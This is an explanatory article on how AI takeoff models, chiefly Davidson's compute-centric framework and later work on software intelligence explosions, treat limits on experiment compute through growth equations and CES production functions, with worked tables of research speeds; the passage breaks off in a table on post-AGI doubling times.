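# How AI takeoff models treat limits on compute for experiments

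## What takeoff models calculate and where experiment compute enters

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being partly useful in research and the economy to matching and then far exceeding people. A takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how fast that happens. Researchers have published several since 2023, and they share a feedback loop in which AI systems help improve AI and the improved systems help more. Progress may or may not speed up as a result. The loop depends on computing power as well as intelligence, because researchers, whether human or AI, have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips.

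Modelers choose different start and end points for takeoff. One option is to use economic growth rates, say from 5% a year to 30%. Growth is easy to measure but may lag far behind what AI can do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) instead estimates how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them.

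Davidson estimates the length of a takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more computation, adjusted for software quality, it takes to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The speed is how quickly that adjusted computation grows in the largest training run. With people doing all the research, a simple version of the model gave about half an order of magnitude a year, and so a takeoff of eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave about twelve years. When Davidson then let AI take over a growing share of the work in research and the wider economy, the takeoff shortened to about five years. Automation accounts for all of that last difference, so the estimate depends heavily on how one models it.

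Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start their analysis later, at the point where AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development. They focus less on how many years progress would take than on whether it would keep accelerating from then on through better software alone, without more chips. They call that outcome a software intelligence explosion.

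### Three uses of a laboratory's compute

A company that develops AI has a stock of chips, usually rented, and puts it to three uses.

One use of compute is the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

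Another use of compute is running finished AI systems, which the industry calls inference. Most people encounter inference through chatbots. The copies that matter for takeoff models are the ones a company runs to do its own research. These copies occupy chips, so AI labor also uses compute.

Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to train many smaller models before their company commits months of a large cluster's time to a final training run. They train these models to find out whether a new architecture helps, whether a gain at small scale holds at a larger one, or which mixture of data works best.

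Companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips among these uses. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research bill spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure, bringing the total for training and research to $5 billion. A three-year schedule would have made it $6 billion. Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. The latest version of the comparison, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), puts those runs at 9.6% of the $5 billion.

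Of the whole $6.8 billion, roughly 7% went to final training runs, 26% to inference and 66% to everything else. Besides experiments, the 66% includes basic research, models that OpenAI trained but never released, and the generation of synthetic data (material that AI systems produce for training later models), so it is closer to an upper bound on experiment compute than an estimate of it. The figures also measure dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle while researchers debug, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next.

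The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. Denain and Wu used stock-exchange filings to make the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, and got 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

Newer but less detailed figures exist for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. This estimate combines compute for copies of Claude working on research with compute for the experiments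 that test their ideas, two inputs that takeoff modelers need to separate.

Forecasters have had to guess how the split of compute will change once AI does most of the research. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that in 2027 the leading company would give 35% of its compute to experiments, 20% to synthetic data and only 5–10% to running AI researchers. If that is anywhere near right, an AI researcher's experiments will use much more compute than running the researcher.

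### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress means improvement in AI algorithms and methods. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. "Software" here includes the model's structure, the training procedure, the choice of data, and the programs that engineers build around a model so that it can use tools or work through long tasks.

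Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to train a system to a fixed level of accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, they cite an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency doubled every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their own working estimate is about 6 months, midway between Epoch AI's and an informal estimate of about 4 months based on the price of running models. The 8-month estimate leaves out gains that developers make after the main training, while the 4-month estimate also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Six months is a reasonable compromise, but no one has measured it directly.

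Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Suppose a laboratory's chips perform 100 units of computation a day, and set the efficiency of today's software at 1. If software efficiency doubles every 6 months, it reaches 4 after a year, and the same chips can do work that would have taken 400 units a day with the old software. If the laboratory also triples its chips over that year, its effective compute is 300 × 4 = 1,200 units a day, twelve times the starting amount. Takeoff models track effective compute on the assumption that an AI's abilities depend on it, whether the growth comes from hardware or software.

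Much of what has made AI more useful is new ability, which is hard to express as a saving in compute. Training a model on human feedback so that it answers questions, instead of only continuing a text, is software progress by any ordinary meaning, yet there is no obvious number of chips that it replaced. Davidson's framework counts every algorithmic advance as additional effective compute. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it assumes that enough computation with the old methods would have produced the same ability.

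### The growth equation

To get from research effort to software progress, most takeoff models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set it out in a form that carries over to software:

(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × S^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software, the fraction by which it improves per month or year. On the right, S is the current level of software efficiency, and I is research input, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

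The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The gain is smaller because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. At β = 0, the thousandth improvement is as easy to find as the first. At β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate a given team can achieve.

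The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is the returns to software research. When research input and software both grow at steady rates, software grows r times as fast as research input. This is because software's growth rate stays constant only if the right side of the equation does, which requires the gain from more researchers to exactly offset the growing difficulty. With r = 1.5 and a research workforce growing at 20% a year, software improves at 30% a year. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the work done on the problem so far, doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research input quadruples efficiency.

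The equation describes smooth progress, but actual progress can be uneven. Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose efficiency Erdil and colleagues tracked over a decade, improved gradually for years and then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. The equation is also hard to fit to data. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no available measure of research input explains the record significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect. Modelers use the equation because it represents the two forces they care about simply, although the data have given it only modest support.

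### A thousand AI researchers on fixed hardware

Now suppose that AI systems do the research, in a laboratory whose chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, each a copy of a program that does the work of one skilled person. Suppose also that the laboratory never gets another chip. Real laboratories do get more, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Holding the hardware fixed isolates what software can do alone. Finally, suppose for now that research needs only labor.

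When software efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half the computation, so the same chips can run 2,000 researchers instead of 1,000. Research input therefore grows without any hiring, in proportion to software efficiency, so I = 1,000 × S, where S starts at 1. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1, and falls if λ is less than β.

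If λ = 1, there are twice as many researchers after the first doubling, and they supply twice the total research effort. If β is 0.5, the remaining problems are about 1.4 times harder, so software grows about 1.4 times as fast as before. If β is 2, the problems are four times harder, so software grows half as fast as before. The table shows five doublings, on the arbitrary assumption that the first takes a year.

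| AI researchers when the doubling begins | Months it takes if r = 2 (β = 0.5) | Months if r = 1 (β = 1) | Months if r = 0.5 (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 4,000 | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 8,000 | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 12 | 192 |

With r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 41 months. The equation must stop holding before then, because software cannot reduce the computation a task needs to zero, but it does describe an explosion until growth reaches some limit. With r = 0.5, the workforce keeps growing and software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

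Only r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so depends on the individual values of λ and β. Halving them to 0.5 and 0.25 leaves r at 2, but the fifth doubling then takes 6 months instead of the 3 months in the table.

Eth and Davidson expect that a company able to automate its research could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. In their model, this causes a large initial jump in the pace of progress whatever the value of r, and r determines whether the pace then keeps rising. They conclude that r is probably above 1, based on past growth in software efficiency and in the number of human researchers.

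### When research also needs compute that does not grow

The thousand AI researchers had no compute for testing their ideas. Erdil and colleagues give this omission as an example of how an estimate can go wrong. Someone who explains software progress by the number of researchers may miss that compute for experiments also grew and contributed to that progress. Eth and Davidson name limited compute for experiments as one of two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. The other is the months it takes to train each new generation of AI.

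If the laboratory has a second block of 10,000 chips reserved for experiments, each researcher starts with ten. After one doubling of software, each has five. After ten doublings, there are about a million researchers, and roughly a hundred of them share each chip.

This may hardly matter, because a million tireless researchers could think longer before each test, reject weak ideas without testing them and learn more from every run. If extra thought could fully make up for missing experiments, the table would not change. If it could not make up for them at all, each useful result would take a fixed number of chip-hours, and the additional researchers would wait for chips. Research input would then stay at its starting level while the problems kept getting harder, so progress would slow at any value of r. In the r = 2 column, the fifth doubling would take 48 months instead of the table's 3.

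Better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson argue it has in the past, so the same 10,000 chips could run more experiments. How many more depends on how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted.

So the condition that r exceed 1 accounts only for labor. A takeoff model also has to account for how the result changes if research needs compute that does not grow. Most modelers do this with a CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function, a formula from economics in which a single number sets how well one input can replace another.

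## How the substitution parameter sets a maximum research speed

Economists introduced the CES function in the 1950s to describe how inputs such as workers and machinery combine to produce goods. For AI research, the inputs are research labor L and experiment compute K, and the output Y is the speed of research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If K = 1 and L = 1 stand for today's compute and research labor, then Y = 1 is today's research speed. Other values are multiples of today's, so a laboratory with L = 10 has ten times today's research labor. The compute weight α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets how well one can replace the other. In a takeoff model, Y replaces the research input I in the growth equation.

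At ρ = 1, its maximum value, the function is a weighted sum, and enough researchers could make up for having no compute. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, Y approaches whichever of K and L is smaller, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Modelers mostly argue about values between −1 and 0.

At exactly ρ = 0 the exponent 1/ρ has no meaning, but as ρ gets closer to 0 the function gets closer to a simpler one:

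Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists used for decades before CES. With α = 0.5 and compute fixed at 1, research speed is the square root of research labor, so a hundred times the labor makes research ten times as fast. Each additional unit of labor adds less speed than the one before, but research speed has no maximum.

Many papers report the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), instead of ρ. The two are related by σ = 1/(1−ρ), so ρ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5, and ρ = 0 to σ = 1. The elasticity describes how far a laboratory shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory with σ = 0.5 will use about 5% more compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2 about 21% more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence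 Explosion?*, use this relationship to estimate σ from AI companies' past spending. Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

### The ceiling

If a laboratory keeps its experiment compute at K = 1 and adds researchers without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero when ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.2, for example, L^ρ is 0.63 when L = 10, 0.25 when L = 1,000 and 0.1 when L = 100,000. As the labor term shrinks, the sum inside the brackets approaches α, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ).

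With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 0.5 to the power of −5, or 32. Research could approach but never reach 32 times today's speed, however many researchers the laboratory added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this limit the "max speed" of AI software progress. The limit also applies if the researchers get better, because the note counts smarter and faster AI as additional labor.

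The table gives research speeds for α = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 65.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | No limit |

The disagreement is easy to underestimate from the σ column because a small difference in elasticity can greatly change the maximum research speed. An elasticity of 0.83 limits the speedup to a factor of 32, while an elasticity of 1 sets no limit.

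These figures assume that progress is proportional to research effort. Whitfill and Wu raise the output of the CES function to the power λ to account for researchers duplicating each other's work, which also lowers the maximum. With λ = 0.5, a maximum of 32 becomes the square root of 32, or about 5.7.

The ceiling is also proportional to K, so a laboratory that triples its experiment compute triples its maximum research speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out experiment compute and instead uses a related CES function in which the scarce input is human researchers, who must do every task that AI cannot. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labor could raise research output about 5.9-fold if AI could do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. This ceiling rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks, whereas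 a ceiling set by experiment compute rises only if the laboratory gets more chips or finds ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

### Why the settings agree early and diverge later

The settings in the table from ρ = −0.4 to ρ = 0 all give speeds between 2.4 and 3.2 with ten times the labor, but range from 5.5 to 316 with a hundred thousand times the labor.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes. (The elasticity of substitution is a different quantity, which concerns the ratio of two inputs.) At the starting point, K = 1 and L = 1, the elasticity of research speed to labor is 1−α, whatever the value of ρ. With α = 0.5, 1% more labor makes research 0.5% faster.

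ρ determines how quickly that return falls as compute becomes scarce relative to labor. At ρ = 0, it stays at 0.5%. At ρ = −0.2, it falls to 0.39% when the laboratory has ten times the labor, 0.20% at a thousand times and 0.09% at a hundred thousand times. At ρ = −1, it falls to 0.09% with only ten times the labor. Small differences in the return compound over many doublings of the workforce.

Approaching the ceiling also takes far more labor when ρ is near zero. Reaching half the maximum speed takes about 17 times the labor at ρ = −0.4, about 14,000 times at ρ = −0.2, and about 280 billion times at ρ = −0.1. The ceiling of 1,024 at ρ = −0.1 therefore matters little in practice, because some other part of the model would stop holding long before research got near that speed.

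Forethought concludes that the choice of ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes no big difference while total research labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but makes a large one from about 100,000 times. This is fair at 10 times but harder to accept at 1,000 times, where research is three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

ρ is hard to measure because different values predict similar research speeds when labor increases only a little. If a laboratory doubled its researchers and kept its compute fixed, research would become 1.33 times as fast at ρ = −1 and 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0. Telling a 33% gain from a 41% gain would require unusually clean data, yet ρ = −1 implies that research can never more than double in speed, while ρ = 0 implies no limit. Forethought points out that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold.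 Using such an estimate for a thousandfold change assumes that ρ stays the same over the whole range. The CES function has that assumption built in ("constant elasticity"), but nobody has tested it over such a range.

### The weight on compute

Forethought sets α at 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important than ρ, but the formula for the maximum speed, α^(1/ρ), doesn't justify this. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum speed is 32 if α is 0.5, about 412 if α is 0.3, and about 6 if α is 0.7. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the maximum speed about as much as moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.39.

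Unlike ρ, α also affects research speed from the start. At ρ = −0.2, ten times the labor makes research 4.5 times as fast if α is 0.3, but only 1.8 times as fast if α is 0.7. The effect of the first tenfold increase in AI labor therefore depends more on α than on ρ.

The meaning of α depends on the units used to measure the inputs. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, gives the example of a goldsmith who spends equal amounts on gold and skilled labor, in a CES function with ρ = −1. The weight on gold is 100/101 if the goldsmith measures the gold in grams and 1/10,001 if he measures it in tonnes, even though gold is half of his spending in both cases. Embrey solves this by dividing each input by its amount at a chosen baseline, as we do when we set K and L to 1 today. Each weight then equals that input's share of spending at the baseline, if the business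 divides its budget efficiently.

α should be roughly the share of today's research budget that goes to experiment compute. No AI company publishes that figure, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If research budgets divided the same way, with everything else going to experiments, α would be about two thirds, and the maximum speed at ρ = −0.2 would be 7.6 instead of the 32 that α = 0.5 gives. This estimate is rough because the cost of training a model includes the final training run, but it suggests that 0.5 was chosen more for convenience than from measurement.

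The maximum speedup is relative to the research speed at the time α was set. Suppose ρ is −0.2, α is 0.5, and a laboratory has already increased its labor tenfold, which makes its research 2.8 times as fast. The maximum is 32 times the original speed, so research can speed up by at most another factor of 11.5. A modeler who uses this later point as the new baseline has to raise α to 0.61, because compute is now scarcer relative to labor and accounts for a larger share of the budget. Leaving α at 0.5 would wrongly allow another 32-fold speedup.

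### How a ceiling leads to a slowdown

A maximum research speed limits how fast progress can go, but does not by itself make progress slow down or end. Suppose a laboratory's software efficiency doubled every six months, and unlimited labor then raised its research speed to a ceiling of 32 times the earlier speed. If ideas never got harder to find, so that β in the growth equation was 0, efficiency would now double about every six days, and progress would continue at this rate indefinitely without accelerating.

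If ideas get harder to find, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last, because research is already at its maximum speed. Software still improves, and its efficiency eventually passes any given level.

Progress would end only if software could not be improved any further. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency today, they can improve by at most a factor of two, however fast the research goes. A CES function does not include this kind of limit on total improvement.

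A slowdown would begin well before research reached its maximum speed. In the earlier example of a laboratory whose AI researchers multiply as software improves, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months and the fifth took 3 when research needed only labor. Suppose instead that experiment compute has a weight of α = 0.5 and that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. At ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, research speed has no maximum, but every doubling still takes 12 months. With compute fixed, a 1% increase in labor raises research speed by only about (1−α)%, so r has to exceed 1/(1−α), here 2, instead of 1 for doublings to get faster. The fifth doubling takes about 15 months at ρ = −0.2 and about 29 at ρ = −1.

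With a smaller β, progress can accelerate for a while. The next table lowers β to 0.25 and leaves λ and α unchanged. "Research speed" is the output of the CES function, and the growth rates also account for ideas getting harder to find. All figures are multiples of their starting values.

| Software efficiency | Research speed at ρ = −0.2 | Growth rate at ρ = −0.2 | Growth rate at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
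| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 17.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 0.7 | 31.6 |

At ρ = −0.2, growth in software efficiency speeds up until software is 243 times as efficient as at the start, and then slows. At that point, another 1% of labor makes research only 0.25% faster, which just offsets the increase in difficulty. Research speed is then 7.6, less than a quarter of the maximum of 32, and software efficiency never grows at more than twice its original rate.

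Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of episode as a growth spurt. They say progress accelerates as long as a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. This condition can hold today but fail once an input becomes scarce. Tadepalli counts only acceleration that never fades as a software intelligence explosion, which excludes such episodes. Whitfill and Wu also look at the long run, and find that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI.

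Research can speed up greatly without meeting these long-run conditions. Suppose that automation gives a laboratory a thousand times its previous research labor overnight, with α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2, λ = 1 and β = 0.25 as before. Research becomes 10.4 times as fast, and software that had been doubling every six months starts to double every two or three weeks. Another 1% of labor now makes research only 0.20% faster, which is less than the increase in difficulty, so growth slows from the first day. By the definitions of Tadepalli and of Whitfill and Wu, this is not an explosion. But the laboratory would improve its software efficiency by five orders of magnitude in about two years, compared with more than eight years at a steady doubling every six months. Forethought instead defines an explosion as growth of five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year without new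 hardware. The laboratory would take about twice that long, but a somewhat higher ρ or lower α would be enough for it to meet the threshold.

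## Experiment compute in the 2023 compute-centric takeoff model

Davidson estimated takeoff speeds in 2023 with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. He designed it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Epoch AI programmed it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone could rerun the simulation with different inputs.

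The model covers the whole world economy, with software, chips and investment all growing together, so a shortage of experiment compute is only one of many things that can slow research. Davidson also described the role of experiments differently at different points in his report, which makes it harder to tell what he assumed in his forecasts.

### How the largest training run grows

In the model, what AI can do depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson defined AGI as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He guessed that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations, and that training AI that could perform 20% of those tasks would take 10^32, so the gap between the two is four orders of magnitude.

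He had only loose evidence for the size of this gap. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might need two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. The correlation between brain size and IQ in people suggested about two orders of magnitude. Businesses also organize work around people who do whole jobs, so AI may be of little use in a job until it can do nearly all of it, which would make the gap smaller.

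The effective compute of the largest run is the product of software efficiency, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the run, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's summary, estimates each rate starting when governments and companies "wake up" to AI's economic value. In the model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

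From then on, even without help from AI, Davidson expected spending on the largest run to grow by 97% a year while developers put a rising share of the world's chips into a single run. Once that share reached its limit, spending would grow by 22% a year, as fast as the industry could expand chip production. Computation per dollar would double about every three years at first, then faster. Software efficiency would grow by 31% a year, doubling every 2.2 years.

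At that rate, software efficiency rises about twelvefold over the eight years that takeoff lasts in the simple version of the model. Better software accounts for only about one of the four orders of magnitude, and chips and money account for the other three. Even if software stopped improving, this takeoff would last about 11 years instead of 8. A limit on compute for experiments can matter much more once AI starts doing the research.

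### The returns to software research

Davidson expected spending on software research to grow by 25% a year, and he set r, the returns to software research, at 1.25. Multiplying the two gives the 31%.

Davidson estimated r from image recognition, where OpenAI's 16-month doubling time for efficiency implies growth of about 52% a year. A dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, which measured research effort by the number of people publishing computer vision papers, implied that research input grew by about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.5. The *Takeoff speeds report* halves this, on the grounds that researchers get unusually quick feedback in image recognition and would probably improve more slowly at training something nobody had built before. In his random simulations, he let r vary from 0.8 to 5.

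Davidson halved r for reasons unrelated to experiments, but the lower value makes acceleration much more sensitive to limits on experiment compute. If experiment compute is fixed and has a weight of α, software doublings get shorter only if r exceeds 1/(1−α), even in the Cobb-Douglas case. Halving r from 2.5 to 1.25 therefore lowers the α above which acceleration is prevented from 0.6 to 0.2.

### How AI takes over research tasks

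The model treats software research as a large number of tasks, some of which AI can do earlier than others. In the simplified form that the *Takeoff speeds report* uses to explain it, research input is:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI does. Research input depends only on people when f is 0 and only on AI when f is 1. When f is 1, doubling C doubles research input.

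In the model, AI takes over a task once a training run has been large enough to produce AI that can perform it and there is enough compute to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it. Davidson found that a lack of compute to run these copies rarely delayed automation, because the compute used for a very large training run can afterwards run an enormous number of AI workers.

Better software speeds up research in two ways. It raises the effective compute of the largest training run, so AI can do more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more AI workers on the tasks AI can already do. If effective compute grows by 100% a year, AI adds more than new human researchers to the growth of research input once f passes about 25%. Davidson thought about 35% was more realistic after allowing for bottlenecks.

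The full simulation models the bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't do yet with a CES function, using a best-guess ρ of −0.5. This ρ describes how well more work on one cognitive task makes up for less work on another, and has nothing to do with experiments. In Davidson's formula, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, and by at most 1/(1−x)^3, the limit with unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks. Automating half of all research tasks would therefore make research between 2 and 8 times as fast, and automating three quarters would make it between 4 and 64 times as fast.

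Davidson's own guesses were near the bottom of these ranges. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post introducing the draft report, he estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by a factor of about 1.8. The formula's upper limits for these two cases are 1.95 and 4.6.

As x approaches 1, the maximum goes to infinity. Once AI can do every cognitive task, only physical inputs can limit research.

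### Two accounts of experiments

Outside software, the model assumes that machines and equipment (capital) perform a fixed share of tasks, which neither people nor AI can do. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, this share is 50% in the wider economy and 30% in hardware research, where engineers have to test materials and new chip designs.

A footnote in Part 1 of the same report gives the share for software research as 0%. Another, on how quickly software would double after AGI, says that "the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments". A third discusses whether running experiments is a crucial task that computers already perform, but leaves the question to an appendix marked "TODO".

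But the main text of Part 1 contradicts these footnotes. Just after the equation for research input, Davidson writes that physical compute performs a constant fraction of tasks in the Full Takeoff Model, and that he leaves this out of the equation for simplicity. His June 2023 summary supports the main text. In it, he explains that compute for experiments plays the role in software research that capital plays elsewhere, and that limits on it could hold back progress.

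The likeliest explanation is that Davidson added the experiment term late and didn't update every footnote. Other figures also differ between the two documents:

| | *Takeoff speeds report*, Part 1 | Summary, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute in software research | Footnotes leave it out; main text includes it | Included |
| Largest increase in GDP from unlimited AI labor, with capital fixed | About 4-fold | About 6-fold |
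| Limit on the share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers | About 10% | About 20% |

The summary is the better guide to the released model, and the 0% share probably describes an earlier or simplified version. The overview in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's account of the mathematics, is too general to show which is right. It lists capital, labor and effective compute as inputs to all three production functions (goods and services, hardware research and software research) and does not list experiments separately.

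The strength of the experiment term is unclear because Davidson's summary gives neither a weight nor a ρ for it. He makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would make hardware research about 100 times as fast, but he gives no such maximum for software.

The hardware figure at least shows how strong a limit he considered reasonable for a physical input. With a weight of 0.3, the formula for the maximum speed, α^(1/ρ), gives 100 when ρ is about −0.26. For GDP, a weight of 0.5 and a maximum of 6 give a ρ of about −0.4. Both values are well below the Cobb-Douglas value of 0. Software experiments may be easier to replace with thought than laboratory equipment is, so neither value necessarily applies to them.

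Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures the physical input to software research in physical compute, without any multiplier for better software. The passage refers to hardware research, but this seems to be a slip, since capital is already the physical input to hardware research. On this assumption, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers but not more experiments, so the maximum research speed rises only when the world makes more or better chips.

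### The forecasts and their sensitivity

Davidson's estimate of a five-year takeoff came from a single simulation with his best guess for every input. He also ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median was shorter than five years partly because the typical gap in these runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4. The runs also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be speeding up its own development when takeoff began.

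The median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports slightly different results, a median takeoff of 3.6 years and AGI in 2045.

Davidson then adjusted the results for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to work. His personal median was 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

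To find out which inputs mattered most, he moved each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others at his best guesses. The training requirement for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap of four orders of magnitude. The penalty for having many researchers work at once (λ in the growth equation) and the returns to software research came next. The sixth most important input was how strongly unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research. Experiment compute was not among the seven inputs he listed as most important.

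This is weak evidence that experiments don't matter, because the analysis measured the time until AI can do all cognitive tasks. Until then, the tasks that only people can do slow research, and would do so even with unlimited compute for experiments. Experiment compute is most likely to become the main limit after the last of those tasks is automated, which is after the period the analysis measured.

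### After AGI

A limit on experiments would therefore most change the forecast for what happens after AGI. Davidson expected less than a year to pass between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. His main reason was that AGI would multiply the labor in software research by more than ten, and software was already doubling about once a year.

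A worked example in the *Takeoff speeds report* shows why software could improve quickly once AGI arrives. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers take two years to double software efficiency, or 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, ideas are harder to find and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But if AGI took 10^32 operations to train over four months, a tenth of the same compute could run 100 million AGIs. They would do the work in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

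If AGI instead took 10^36 operations to train, his central guess, and needed no more compute to run, the same tenth would run a trillion AGIs. They would do the 4 million researcher-years of work in about two minutes. Nobody could train and test even a small model in that time, so something other than labor has to limit the speed of progress. Davidson says experiments become a concern once doublings take only a couple of weeks.

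To see how much they could matter, suppose that two million people do this research just before AGI, with enough experiment compute to double software efficiency every two years. The table shows how long a doubling would take at the new pace if experiment compute stayed fixed. The second row uses the values that reproduce Davidson's maximum for hardware research, and the third uses the earlier example with a maximum speed of 32.

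| Assumption about experiments | 100 million AGIs | 1 trillion AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs only labor | 2 weeks | 2 minutes |
| α = 0.3, ρ = −0.26 | 2.5 months | 9 days |
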